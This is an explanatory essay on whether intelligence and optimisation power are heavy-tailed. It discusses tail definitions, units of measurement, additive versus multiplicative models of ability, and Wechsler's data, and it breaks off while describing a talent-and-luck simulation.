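# Are measures of intelligence and optimisation power heavy-tailed?

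## What a heavy tail is and what must be specified first

Intelligence is, broadly, the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task. People disagree about how widely it varies. Some hold that it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), so that even the most able person is only modestly above average. Others argue that IQ scores follow a bell curve only because test makers scale them that way. They say that performance at real tasks varies by large factors, and that intelligence is therefore heavy-tailed. A similar question arises about optimisation power, which is how far a process, such as a person planning, a computer search or natural selection, pushes outcomes up a preference ordering (a ranking from worse to better).

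If a measure has a thin tail, the cases already seen are a fair guide to the extremes, but if the tail is heavy, a handful of extreme cases can make up much of the total, and the next record may be much larger than the last.

### Distributions and their tails

A distribution gives the probability of each value of a quantity, or the share of cases that take it. The upper tail is the part that covers large values, and we usually describe it by the probability of exceeding some value x as x grows. Men's heights have an unremarkable tail, since the average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall and most men are within 10 inches of that. One person's wealth, however, can be a thousand or a million times another's. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold difference is three orders of magnitude.

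In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart define heavy tails by comparison with the exponential distribution, in which the probability of exceeding x shrinks by the same proportion with every equal step in x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding a large value falls more slowly than that of any exponential, however slow the exponential. In symbols, for every positive number μ, the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−μx) has no upper bound as x increases. Every other distribution is thin-tailed, including the exponential itself and the normal distribution, whose tail falls faster still. Usage varies between fields, and some writers reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance, which would exclude the lognormal distribution described next.

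A positive quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale multiply the quantity by equal factors, so it is as likely to be more than ten times its median as less than a tenth of it. The lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed, but its mean and variance are finite.

In a Pareto distribution, or power law, the chance of exceeding x is P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and α is the tail index. The smaller the index, the heavier the tail. Doubling x divides the fraction of cases above it by four if the index is 2, but only by two if it is 1. The variance is infinite at an index of 2 or less. At 1 or less the mean is infinite too, so the average of a sample never settles on a fixed value, however many cases one collects.

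The Pareto distribution is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who plotted the fraction of people whose wealth exceeded a given amount, as *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) recounts. The rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth is also named after him. Only one tail index, about 1.16, gives exactly that split. Many authors instead quote the exponent of the probability density, which is the tail index plus one, so *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) gives the 80/20 exponent as about 2.16. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives an exponent of 2.1 for American wealth, which corresponds to a tail index of 1.1. At that index, the richest fifth hold about 86% of the wealth.

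The table compares four distributions, each with a median of 100. The last column gives the share of the total that belongs to the top 1% of cases.

| Distribution | Value that 1 case in 1,000 exceeds | Value that 1 case in 1,000,000 exceeds | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 15 | 146 | 171 | 1.4% |
| Exponential | 997 | 1,993 | 5.6% |
| Lognormal, standard deviation of the natural logarithm 1 | 2,200 | 11,600 | 9.2% |
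| Pareto, tail index 2 | 2,240 | 70,700 | 10% |

Readers can check these figures with a calculator. In a normal distribution, one case in a thousand lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, and one in a million more than 4.75. The values in the lognormal row are 100 times e raised to those two powers. In the Pareto row, the smallest value is 70.7, and the one-in-a-million value is 1,000 times that because 1,000 is the square root of a million.

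Between the two middle columns, from one in a thousand to one in a million, the normal value rises by 25, less than the 46 between its median and its one-in-a-thousand value. The exponential value rises by about as much as it did over that earlier interval. The lognormal value multiplies by about five and the Pareto value by about 32. These two heavy-tailed distributions are nearly equal at one in a thousand but differ sixfold at one in a million, so a few thousand observations would leave the size of the real extremes very uncertain.

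The distributions also differ in how far the cases above a threshold lie beyond it on average. As the threshold rises, that distance shrinks for a normal distribution, stays constant for an exponential, and eventually grows for lognormal and Pareto distributions. If wealth follows a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2, people who own more than a million own two million on average, and people who own more than a billion own two billion.

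Daniel and Todd's review of research on achievement, *How much does performance differ between people?*, illustrates this with people who walk into a room one at a time. If the two tallest so far are 1.75 m and 1.80 m, the next record is much more likely to be 1.83 m than 2 m. With wealth, the margins between records grow. The first billionaire may well arrive when nobody else in the room has half a billion, and may own more than all the others put together. Wierman, in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, reasons from a total to its likely cause. If 50 students have a combined height of about 300 feet and a combined 1,025,000 Instagram followers, the height is probably due to many of them being a little tall, and the follower count to one celebrity with about a million.

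### The quantity, the population and the range

We can't answer "Is intelligence heavy-tailed?" until we specify the quantity and its unit, the population, and the range of values that matters.

The quantity matters because a tail is a property of a set of numbers, and the same objects can be measured in several ways. Daniel and Todd's example is films. IMDb users rate films from 1 to 10, so no film can score a hundred times as much as a middling one, whereas box office revenue has no such ceiling. Units matter when they stretch the scale unevenly. Counting wealth in cents instead of dollars leaves the tail as heavy as before, but taking the logarithm of wealth makes it lighter. If the lognormal row of the table is counted in powers of ten, the one-in-a-thousand case is 1.3 units above the median and the one-in-a-million case is 2.1 units above it, as in a normal distribution. Someone who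 says that intelligence is normal and someone who says it is heavy-tailed may both be right, if the first means a test score and the second means the amount of work done.

The population is the set of people, AI systems, tasks, or outcomes of a random process that the distribution describes. Daniel and Todd use American wealth to show how much the choice of population can matter. In 2010 the richest 1% of all households held 34% of the wealth. Among individuals with more than $600 million in 2003, the richest 1% held 68% of the group's wealth, according to a fitted power law. Daniel and Todd suspect that tails are generally heavier in more selected groups but do not know how far this holds. The choice matters at least as much for intelligence. A bell curve fitted to living people puts no limit on the intelligence of a machine or another species, because neither belongs to the population the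 curve describes.

The range matters because the strict definition concerns what happens as x goes to infinity, which nobody observes. A distribution of incomes that looked thin-tailed up to 10^100 dollars and turned heavy only beyond that would count as heavy-tailed, even though no income will ever come near that figure. A bounded quantity is one with fixed lower and upper limits, such as a probability, which lies between 0 and 1. It can look heavy-tailed over part of its range, but it is never heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because its chance of exceeding the upper limit is zero.

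War deaths are the standard difficult case. A war can't kill more people than are alive, but the range below that limit is so wide that the data alone could lead an analyst to conclude that the mean is infinite, as *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) points out. For conflicts above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) gives a corrected standard deviation of about 308 million, three times the figure computed directly from the sample. The standard deviation is finite because the number of deaths is bounded, but the paper warns that it is an unreliable measure when such extreme values are possible.

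Daniel and Todd therefore distinguish two senses of "heavy-tailed". The strict, asymptotic sense concerns arbitrarily large values. The practical sense concerns only the values one could plausibly meet, so even a bounded quantity can be heavy-tailed in this sense. The practical sense is the useful one for most decisions, but the asymptotic sense still matters to a mathematical argument about unlimited optimisation, where there may be no largest relevant value.

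### High variance, wide span and heavy tails

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. It depends on the unit (heights in centimetres have 10,000 times the variance of the same heights in metres), while the heaviness of a tail does not. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of a million has an enormous variance and a thin tail. A lognormal quantity whose natural logarithm has a standard deviation of only 0.1 is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but its one-in-a-million value is just 1.6 times the median and its top 1% of values make up 1.3% of the total. However, only a heavy-tailed distribution can have infinite variance.

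A quantity can span many orders of magnitude without being heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Suppose a quantity is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 1,000,000, so that as many cases fall between 1 and 10 as between 100,000 and 1,000,000. Its median is 1,000 and it covers six orders of magnitude, but it is not heavy-tailed because it is bounded. One case in a thousand exceeds about 986,000, and one in a million exceeds about 999,986, which is only slightly more.

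The total is still very unevenly distributed. The top 1% of cases account for 13% of it, a larger share than in either heavy-tailed row of the table, and the sixth of cases above 100,000 account for 90%. A wide span can therefore produce the concentration that people associate with heavy tails without producing ever-larger records. Evidence that the best performers account for most of the output supports the claim of concentration, but not, by itself, the further claim that someone far better than the present best remains to be found.

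### How heavy, rather than whether

Daniel and Todd advise against treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property. They suggest choosing how rare an outlier one cares about, say the top 1%, and calculating its share of the total. The top 1% hold 1% of the total if all cases are equal, and their share approaches 100% as a few cases account for nearly all of it. One can compute this share from raw data without deciding which family of distributions fits, and use it to compare families.

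Heavy-tailed distributions differ widely in how much of the total the top 1% hold. For a Pareto distribution with a finite mean, the share of the top fraction p is p^(1 − 1/α), where α is the tail index. The top 1% hold 4.6% at an index of 3, 22% at 1.5, and 53% at 1.16, the index that matches the 80/20 rule. For a lognormal distribution, they hold 37% if the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 2, but 3.4% if it is 0.5, which is less than under the thin-tailed exponential. In data on real achievements, Daniel and Todd found top-1% shares from 4% to over 80% among distributions that count as heavy-tailed, and 3.7% in one that does not.

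The quantity measured must not take negative values, because gains and losses that cancel bring the total towards zero and inflate every share. It also needs a meaningful zero. Daniel and Todd work out that adding the same constant to every case moves the top 1% share towards 1%, and the larger the constant is relative to the mean, the closer it gets. Adding a constant equal to the original mean lowers the exponential's share from 5.6% to 3.3%, although the gaps between cases don't change. For income or the number of problems solved, zero means none, so a share of the total makes sense. A test score whose zero is only a convention gives no such share, so we could learn nothing about intelligence from the 1.4% in the table's normal row even if the numbers were IQ points.

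## Whether a quantity has fixed limits, and how a change of unit alters its tail

A bounded quantity can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, so the first thing to check about a measure of intelligence or optimisation power is whether it has an upper limit.

### Looking for limits

A quantity may be limited by definition. A probability can't exceed 1, and a percentile can't exceed 100. A share of a total, a rating out of ten and a reward that a programmer has scaled to run from 0 to 1 are limited in the same way.

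Daniel and Todd describe IMDb's film ratings, which stop at 10, as thin-tailed "by design". The best films could hold a large share of all rating points only if most films scored far below 1, which they don't. If the average rating is 6, the top 1% of films can hold at most 1.7% of the points. We can't infer the tail of box-office revenue from these ratings. Daniel and Todd cite Michael Tauberg's analysis, in which the top 20% of directors of major American films took 80% of the gross between 1970 and 2018.

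A quantity can have a limit even if its definition doesn't set one. For example, nothing travels faster than light. A search among a million equally likely outcomes can't find one rarer than one in a million, so its optimisation power is at most about 20 bits, if each bit halves the chance of an outcome at least that good. The highest score on a test of 60 one-point questions is 60, but that limit comes from the test, and the people who reach it may differ a great deal in ability.

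A limit far above the observed values, like the world's population for deaths in war, makes little practical difference. If the limit is that high, or there is none, the analyst should ask how many orders of magnitude the observed values cover. In Daniel and Todd's estimates, the one-in-10,000 worker at a simple job such as carrying mail produces 1.7 times as much as the median worker. The corresponding ratio is 25 for scientists' career citations and 1,200 for weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six weeks on it. The choice of distribution hardly matters for the mail carriers, because even the extreme cases lie close to the median. A wide range makes a heavy tail possible but doesn't prove there is one. Daniel and Todd expect heavy tails mainly in complex tasks whose measure can range over many orders of magnitude without an artificial cut-off,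 though they call this view debatable.

### From a bounded quantity to a heavy tail

The same facts can often be expressed in either a bounded or an unbounded unit. A machine's success rate lies between 0 and 1, but its average number of attempts per failure, which is 1 divided by the failure rate, has no upper limit.

| Success rate | Attempts per failure | Odds of success | Base-10 logarithm of attempts per failure |
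|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 98% | 50 | 49 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 999 | 3 |

Raising a success rate from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one, but both multiply the average number of attempts per failure by ten.

To find the tail in a new unit, we translate the threshold back into the old one. If Y = g(X) and g is increasing, then Y exceeds y exactly when X exceeds the value that g turns into y:

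P(Y > y) = P(X > g⁻¹(y)).

If g is decreasing, as in g(X) = 1/X, large values of Y come from small values of X, and the right-hand side becomes P(X < g⁻¹(y)). *Skewed and Extreme* (2016) gives the same rule in terms of the cumulative distribution, which is the probability that a variable is at or below a given value.

Now let X have an upper limit of 1, and suppose that the chance of lying within a small distance ε of the limit behaves like cε^α, where c and α are positive constants. Let Y = 1/(1 − X), which is attempts per failure if X is a success rate. Y exceeds y exactly when 1 − X is less than 1/y, so for large y

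P(Y > y) = P(1 − X < 1/y) ≈ c·y^(−α).

This is a power-law tail with index α. If we take the logarithm instead and let Z = −ln(1 − X), then Z exceeds z exactly when 1 − X is less than e^(−z), so

P(Z > z) ≈ c·e^(−αz).

This tail is exponential and therefore thin. The odds, X/(1 − X), equal Y − 1, so they have the same tail index as Y. The logarithm of the odds, which is the scale used for Elo chess ratings, behaves like Z when X is near its limit.

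The exponent α depends on how densely the cases are clustered near the limit. If success rates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100%, α is 1. One machine in a hundred then makes more than 100 attempts per failure, one in a thousand makes more than 1,000, and the mean number of attempts per failure is infinite. If the density instead falls linearly to zero at 100%, α is 2 and the mean is finite.

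A ceiling below 1 removes the heavy tail. If 2% of the answers in a test's marking key are wrong, a flawless candidate scores 98%, so nobody can exceed 50 questions per recorded error. There is also no heavy tail if cases become scarce too quickly near 1. For example, if the chance of lying within ε of 1 falls like e^(−1/ε), which is faster than any power of ε, the reciprocal of the distance from 1 has only an exponential tail.

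The cases that produce the heavy tail are also the hardest to measure. In 100 attempts, a machine with a true success rate of 99.9% has about a 90% chance of never failing, and a machine at 99.99% has about a 99% chance. The two machines will usually have identical records, although the second averages ten times as many attempts per failure. A perfect record gives no finite estimate of attempts per failure, because the calculation divides by zero.

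The same derivation works at a lower limit of 0. If the chance that X is below ε behaves like cε^α for small ε, then 1/X exceeds a large y with probability about c·y^(−α). For example, the time a worker takes to finish a fixed task is the amount of work divided by the worker's speed. If speeds are uniform between zero and some maximum, the times have a tail index of 1 and an infinite mean, even though none of the speeds is an outlier.

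### Changes that preserve, remove or create a heavy tail

The same rule gives the effect of other common changes of unit. In the table, k is any positive number, and an exponential distribution with rate λ has P(X > x) = e^(−λx).

| Original quantity | Change of unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, tail index α | Multiply by a positive constant | Pareto, tail index α |
| Pareto, tail index α | Raise to the power k | Pareto, tail index α/k |
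| Lognormal | Raise to the power k | Lognormal, with k times the standard deviation of the logarithm |
| Pareto | Take the logarithm | Exponential tail |
| Lognormal | Take the logarithm | Normal |
| Exponential, rate λ | Exponentiate | Pareto, tail index λ |
| Normal | Exponentiate | Lognormal |

*The Pareto Distribution* shows that rescaling a Pareto quantity changes its smallest value but not its index. Adding a constant also leaves a heavy tail heavy, although it lowers the top cases' share of the total.

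Raising a positive quantity to a power of 1 or more always preserves a heavy tail. For example, squaring a Pareto quantity halves its tail index, so an index of 2, with a finite mean, becomes an index of 1, with an infinite mean. Powers between 0 and 1 preserve a heavy tail for Pareto and lognormal quantities, but not in every case. Taking the square root of a Pareto quantity doubles its index, and the tail stays heavy. A quantity with P(X > x) = e^(−√x) is also heavy-tailed, but its square root is exponential and therefore not heavy-tailed.

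Exponentiating has the largest effect of these changes, and Halliwell (2013), an actuarial paper, treats it as the key to heavy tails in insurance losses. The result depends heavily on the original unit. If X is exponential with a rate of 3, then e^X has a tail index of 3 and the top 1% of cases hold 4.6% of the total. Recording X in units half as large doubles every value, which lowers the index of e^X to 1.5 and raises the top 1%'s share to 22%. Someone who argues that real ability grows exponentially with a test score must therefore also state and defend how many points correspond to a doubling of ability.

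### Why an ordinal score has no tail shape of its own

Some numbers carry more information than others. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without spoiling them. Leaving aside numbers that serve only as names, such as those on football shirts, he distinguished three types:

- An ordinal scale records order and nothing else. Minerals with higher numbers on the Mohs scale are harder, but the steps between numbers need not be equal. Any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original.
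- An interval scale also records which differences are equal. Celsius and Fahrenheit are examples. One may multiply by a positive constant and add a constant, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit.
- A ratio scale has a true zero as well, as mass and length do. One may only multiply by a positive constant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the ratio is about 1.1. The entry also describes absolute scales, used for counts and probabilities, which allow no change of unit or zero point.

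Suppes (2009), in *Measurement Theory and Engineering*, uses this to test whether a statement about measured quantities has empirical meaning. To pass, the statement must stay true, or stay false, under every permitted change. He imagines a psychologist who divides children's scores on an ordinal test by their ages. A seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, so the older child has more points per year of age. Relabelling the 3 as a 6 keeps the order of the scores but gives the younger child more points per year, so the comparison depends on the labels.

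We can apply the same test to claims about tails. Shifting or rescaling a quantity never turns a heavy tail into a thin one, so an interval scale is enough to say whether a tail is heavy. Claims about the share held by the top 1% require a ratio scale, because moving the zero changes that share. An ordinal scale is not enough for either kind of claim.

Suppose we can rank people by ability but know nothing more. We can give them scores that follow a normal distribution with a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so that one person in a thousand scores above 146. We can equally well give them scores that follow a Pareto distribution with the same median and a tail index of 2, so that the same people score above 2,240. To convert a score, we find the fraction of people who score below it and look up the score with the same fraction below it in the other distribution. This keeps everyone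 in the same order, so both sets of scores fit the ranking equally well. The tail of an ordinal score therefore depends on how its designer chose to assign the scores.

Stevens counted intelligence scales as ordinal, though he added that they are meant to approximate interval scales. He warned that means and standard deviations are wrong to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal, but he didn't want to outlaw them, because they often lead to fruitful results.

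His conclusions remain in dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scientists and philosophers accepted his classification of scales but argued over what it implies. Rizza (2025) maintains that philosophers still don't adequately understand the mathematical theory of measurement. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, describes a rival view, operationalism, which holds that the measuring procedure defines the attribute. On that view, an intelligence score is simply what the test produces, so its distribution has a definite tail. A statement about that tail is then meaningful, but it is a statement about the test. A second test with different scoring would define a different attribute, and its tail could differ.

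Hand describes conjoint measurement, which can also derive interval scales from an ordering. It applies when an outcome depends on two attributes that don't interact, as the chance of solving a problem might depend on the solver's ability and the problem's easiness. Under certain conditions, one can assign numbers on interval scales so that the outcome equals the sum of the two attributes. These scales don't determine how heavy the tail is, because exponentiating all the numbers gives an equally faithful description in which the attributes multiply. An exponential tail in the first description becomes a Pareto tail in the second. Suppes says of this kind of equivalence that there is "no mathematical basis for choosing between additive and multiplicative representations".

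### Grounds for preferring one unit

A change of unit that preserves the order of values can still reverse a decision based on their average. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two machines. The first has a success rate of 99%, and the second is equally likely to have a rate of 90% or 99.9%. The first has the higher average success rate (99% against 94.95%), but the second has the higher average number of attempts per failure (505 against 100).

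One reason to prefer a unit is that amounts measured in it can be added. The revenues of two films add up to what the studio takes, but two films rated 5 don't make a film rated 10. Any claim about the share of a total depends on this property. However, Hand shows that it still leaves much freedom in choosing a unit. We could record each rod's length as e^length and multiply the numbers when we lay rods end to end. If we join rods at right angles and count the hypotenuse as their combined length, the squares of the lengths add. Electrical resistances add when components are in series, while conductances, which are their reciprocals, add when components are in parallel. Stevens thought measurement theory gave physical addition more prominence than it deserved.

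These examples show that no unit is additive in general, but the way the parts combine often determines which unit to add in a particular case. If 99 resistors of 100 ohms and one of 0.1 ohm are connected in parallel, the small resistor carries 91% of the current, whereas in series it contributes about 0.001% of the total resistance. An engineer who knows the circuit therefore knows which unit to add and whether one component dominates the total.

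Success rates behave similarly. If a task succeeds only when all its independent steps succeed, the logarithms of their success rates add. If a system fails only when all its independent safeguards fail, the logarithms of their failure rates add. Two safeguards that fail 10% and 1% of the time fail together 0.1% of the time. The negative base-10 logarithms of these rates add (1 + 2 = 3), while the numbers of attempts per failure multiply (10 × 100 = 1,000). Additivity is therefore a reason to use the logarithm, which has a thinner tail, rather than the reciprocal.

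A different unit may be better for measuring cost or value. If every failure costs a dollar, 1,000 attempts cost $100 on average at a success rate of 90%, $10 at 99% and $1 at 99.9%. No improvement on 90% can save more than $100, so the value of reliability is bounded. But if a machine earns a dollar per attempt until its first failure destroys it, it earns an average of $10, $100 or $1,000 at the same three rates. Earnings can then be heavy-tailed even though success rates are not. In the earlier choice between two machines, an owner who pays for each failure would make more money on average with the first, while an owner whose machine runs until it breaks would make more with the second.

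One objection is that value differs from person to person. Daniel and Todd accept a similar point about job performance, where they think the right measure depends on the question. This makes the unit relative to a purpose, but not arbitrary, because each owner's contract determines how reliability converts into money. A harder problem is that money may not be the final measure of value. If each doubling of earnings matters equally to an owner, then value to the owner grows with the logarithm of earnings, and a power-law tail in dollars becomes an exponential tail in value.

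Scientists also prefer units that make laws simple. In relativity, two speeds u and v in the same direction combine to give (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²), where c is the speed of light, so two speeds of 0.9c give about 0.994c. Hand points out that if each speed v is converted to tanh⁻¹(v/c), the converted values combine by ordinary addition. They also have no upper limit. Speeds of 0.9c, 0.99c and 0.999c become 1.47, 2.65 and 3.80. A change of unit can therefore remove even a limit that physics imposes from the scale, though the speeds themselves stay the same.

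A unit that simplifies one law may complicate another, which weakens the argument from simplicity. A ruler marked in squared lengths turns Pythagoras's theorem into addition, but finding the total length of a fence in two sections would mean taking the square roots of the readings, adding them and squaring the result. Both rulers describe the same space, so any law stated in one set of numbers can be translated into the other. The argument is strongest when one unit simplifies many separate laws at once, as ordinary length and the Kelvin scale do. Hand similarly considers measures with no deeper justification useful if their relationships with other variables yield good predictions.

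"Heavy-tailed" can describe the world and not only our notation. Most of the current in the parallel circuit flows through one resistor, whatever units the engineer uses. The term is more likely to reflect only notation when nobody can point to a way of combining the parts, a definite cost or a well-tested law. Hand notes that the social and behavioural sciences typically lack any operation like laying rods end to end. In such cases a psychologist can still rank people, but has no grounds for calling the tail of the attribute heavy or thin.

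## Which processes produce heavy tails in ability and output

We can ask how a quantity arises even without an agreed unit for it. Effects that add together usually produce a thin tail, while effects that multiply usually produce a heavy one. People who disagree about how widely intelligence varies often also disagree about whether the effects that produce it add or multiply.

### Adding many small effects

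By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent effects is approximately normal if each has a finite variance and none dominates. For example, someone who tosses 100 coins and scores a point for each head will average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 5. About one trial in a million reaches 74. With 10,000 coins, the average is 5,000 and the one-in-a-million score is about 5,240, less than 5% above the average. The relative spread shrinks because high and low contributions mostly cancel.

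The same reasoning supports a normal distribution for intelligence. Intelligence is highly polygenic, meaning that very many genetic variants each influence it slightly. The standard simplification in genetics, the infinitesimal model, treats such a trait as the sum of countless tiny effects, which makes it normally distributed. Interactions between genes and environment can make the distribution depart from normal, for example if good schooling helps some children much more than others.

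A sum of independent heavy-tailed quantities is also heavy-tailed. If the income from each book has a tail index of 1.5, a publisher's total income from 100 independent books has the same index. When the total is extremely large, it is usually because one book sold extremely well.

### Multiplying factors

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so by the central limit theorem, the product of many independent positive factors is approximately lognormal.

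The physicist William Shockley applied this idea to scientific output in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). He found that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far larger difference than in how fast people run a mile or speak. He concluded that productivity is the product of several nearly independent factors. To publish a paper, a scientist must find a problem, solve it, write up the answer and get it accepted. Someone who is 50% better at each of eight such steps would publish about 26 times as much.

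A lognormal quantity is never zero, but many scientists publish nothing. In the typical laboratory data that Zener (1968) describes, more than a third of the staff published no papers in four years. The lognormal model can still hold for each person's underlying rate of publication. If papers appear at random times, a scientist who averages one paper every eight years has about a 61% chance of publishing none in four years.

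In *Leaky Pipelines*, the essayist Gwern Branwen gives a related example of an output that requires success at several steps in a row. If there are ten steps, someone who succeeds at each step 50% of the time completes all of them about once in 1,000 attempts, while someone who succeeds 90% of the time completes them in 35% of attempts. A less than twofold difference at each step becomes a 357-fold difference overall. But a person who never fails would complete only 2.9 times as many sequences as the person at 90%. Multiplying success rates therefore spreads out weak performers much more than strong ones. Extreme values at the top require at least some factors that can increase a lot.

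### Is intelligence a sum or a product?

A 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site, shows how much the choice between the two models matters. In *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (an OOM is an order of magnitude), tickybob (2025) tried to express human differences as differences in brain size. The standard deviation of neuron counts is at most about 17% of the average, and brain volume accounts for perhaps 5% of the variance in test scores. If neuron count accounted for all of that variance, its standard deviation would need to be √20 times as large, or 76% of the average. Assuming a normal distribution, the most able of 10 billion people would be about 6.5 standard deviations above the average, with the equivalent of about six times the average number of neurons.

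This answer depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution. A lognormal distribution with the same relative spread would put the top person at about 80 times the median instead of six. A normal distribution with that spread can't be right, because it would give about 9% of people a negative number of effective neurons.

The commenter niplav identified this assumption as a crux and described both models. In the multiplicative model, intelligence is the product of factors such as brain volume, synapses per neuron and the insulation of nerve fibres, so one very low factor makes intelligence low overall. In the additive model, intelligence is the sum of these factors, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. The multiplicative model gives a roughly lognormal distribution. However, if every factor has a biological maximum, their product does too, and the tail is heavy only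 in the practical sense.

tickybob objected that test results are close to normal and that the genetic evidence favours addition. Another commenter, Mo Putera, replied that test publishers rescale raw results to a chosen mean and standard deviation, so the scores can't settle the matter. On the genetic evidence, niplav suggested that the additive trait might be the logarithm of a lognormal one.

The suggestion is mathematically sound. If ability is a product, a geneticist who measures its logarithm will find that the effects add. Evidence that effects add therefore supports a normal distribution only on the scale the geneticist used, which could measure either ability itself or its logarithm.

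An outcome with a natural unit could show whether effects add or multiply. Suppose a genetic variant raises the number of problems a person solves in an hour from 10 to 12. The same variant should raise another person's rate from 40 to 42 if effects add, or to 48 if they multiply. However, this would settle the question only for problems solved per hour, and niplav accepted that intelligence may have no natural scale.

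### Testing the product argument with Wechsler's ranges

In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed widely used intelligence tests, measured how far human capacities differ. According to William Stephenson's review of the book, Wechsler collected about ninety sets of measurements and, for each, calculated the ratio between the 999th and the 2nd person in every thousand. The ratio was 1.28 for height, 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.30 for IQ, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a difficult learning test.

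Gwern has used these figures to argue that people differ by a factor of only about two or three in any single capacity. Compound outputs such as published papers vary much more. He suggests this could be because output is the product of several factors, such as intelligence, ideas and work, so modest differences in each can multiply into very large differences in output.

We can check how soon. Suppose output is the product of k independent lognormal factors, each with a ratio r between the two extreme people. The variances of the logarithms add, so the standard deviation of the logarithm of the product is √k times that of one factor. The range of the product is therefore

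r^√k.

If the logarithms of every pair of factors have correlation ρ, the exponent √k becomes √(k + k(k − 1)ρ), which equals k when ρ = 1. The table uses r = 2.5.

| Number of factors | Range if independent | Range if the correlation is 0.3 | Range if perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.9 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 21 | 98 |
| 10 | 18 | 260 | 9,500 |
| 25 | 98 | 500,000 | 8.9 billion |

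Independent factors widen the range slowly, because a person who is exceptional in one is usually ordinary in the others. A fifty-fold range like the one Shockley reported would require 19 of them, and it is hard to name 19 separate abilities that go into a scientific paper. Even 25 independent factors would give the top 1% only about 6% of total output, roughly the same as under an exponential distribution. Matching Daniel and Todd's estimate that the one-in-10,000 scientist has 25 times the median number of career citations would require about 30 factors.

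The argument works much better if the factors are correlated. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so some correlation is realistic, and with a correlation of 0.3, seven factors are enough to produce a fifty-fold range. If the correlation were perfect, five factors would amount to one ability raised to the fifth power. A small advantage in general intelligence could then have a large effect because it helps at every step. This explanation needs fewer factors than Gwern's, but it relies more on one shared ability than on the combination of different ones.

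Another possibility is that some of the factors vary by much more than 2.5 times. Four independent factors with an eightfold range would give a 64-fold range. If one factor had a hundredfold range, multiplying it by four independent factors with Wechsler-sized ranges would increase the total range only from 100 to about 140. Gwern asks why no single step seems to have a range of 10,000, and doesn't know of a quantitative explanation.

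Wechsler's figures may also understate mental differences. Stephenson accepted the narrow ranges for physical capacities but doubted them for psychological ones. On an intelligence test for applicants to University College London, the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, an eightfold range. He thought that a more varied group could produce a ratio in the hundreds, and that the ratio depended entirely on the choice of unit. In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts similarly thinks that the best people are probably many times better than mediocre ones at many tasks, on relatively objective measures.

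The ratios are also meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, which card sorting has but IQ lacks. The product argument therefore has some support where the inputs have natural units, but explaining a fifty-fold difference in output would take many such inputs or strong correlations between them.

### Success that breeds success

Gains can also multiply over time, when one success makes the next larger or more likely. If random growth rates multiply everyone's wealth for the same number of years, wealth becomes approximately lognormal, and the standard deviation of its logarithm grows with the square root of time. A power law requires another condition, such as variation in how long the growth lasts.

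Suppose that each firm's revenue has a 50% chance of doubling every year, and that a firm stops growing permanently the first time it fails to double. Half the firms double their revenue at least once, a quarter reach four times the original amount, and one in 1,024 reaches 1,024 times. The chance of reaching x times the original revenue is 1/x when x is a power of two, which gives a tail index of 1. If the chance of doubling is only 25%, the index is 2. Exponentiating an exponentially distributed quantity gives a Pareto distribution in the same way.

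Popularity can produce a power law in a slightly different way. Imagine a music service where each new play goes to a brand-new song with probability p. Otherwise it goes to an existing song, with a probability proportional to that song's number of plays. The steps are as follows:

1. After t plays in total, a song with c plays gains an average of (1 − p)c/t from the next one.
2. A song that first appeared at play number s therefore has about (t/s)^(1 − p) plays by then.
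3. It has more than x plays if s is less than t·x^(−1/(1 − p)).
4. Songs appear at a steady rate, so the fraction of songs with more than x plays is about x^(−1/(1 − p)).

The tail index is 1/(1 − p), which is about 1.1 if a tenth of plays go to new songs and 2 if half do. All the songs in this model are equally good, and the most popular ones mainly benefit from having appeared first.

Data that look like a power law aren't enough to show that such a process produced them. *Leaky Pipelines* points out that researchers don't always compare power laws carefully with lognormal distributions, which sometimes fit better.

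### The talent-and-luck simulation

Heavy-tailed success can also arise when talent is bounded. *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) simulates the careers of 1,000 people over 40 years, in six-month steps. Each person starts with 10 units of capital and has a fixed talent between 0 and 1, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The people stay in place while 500 points, half of them lucky and half unlucky, wander among them. When a lucky point comes close to a person, their capital doubles with a probability equal to their talent, while an unlucky point always halves it.

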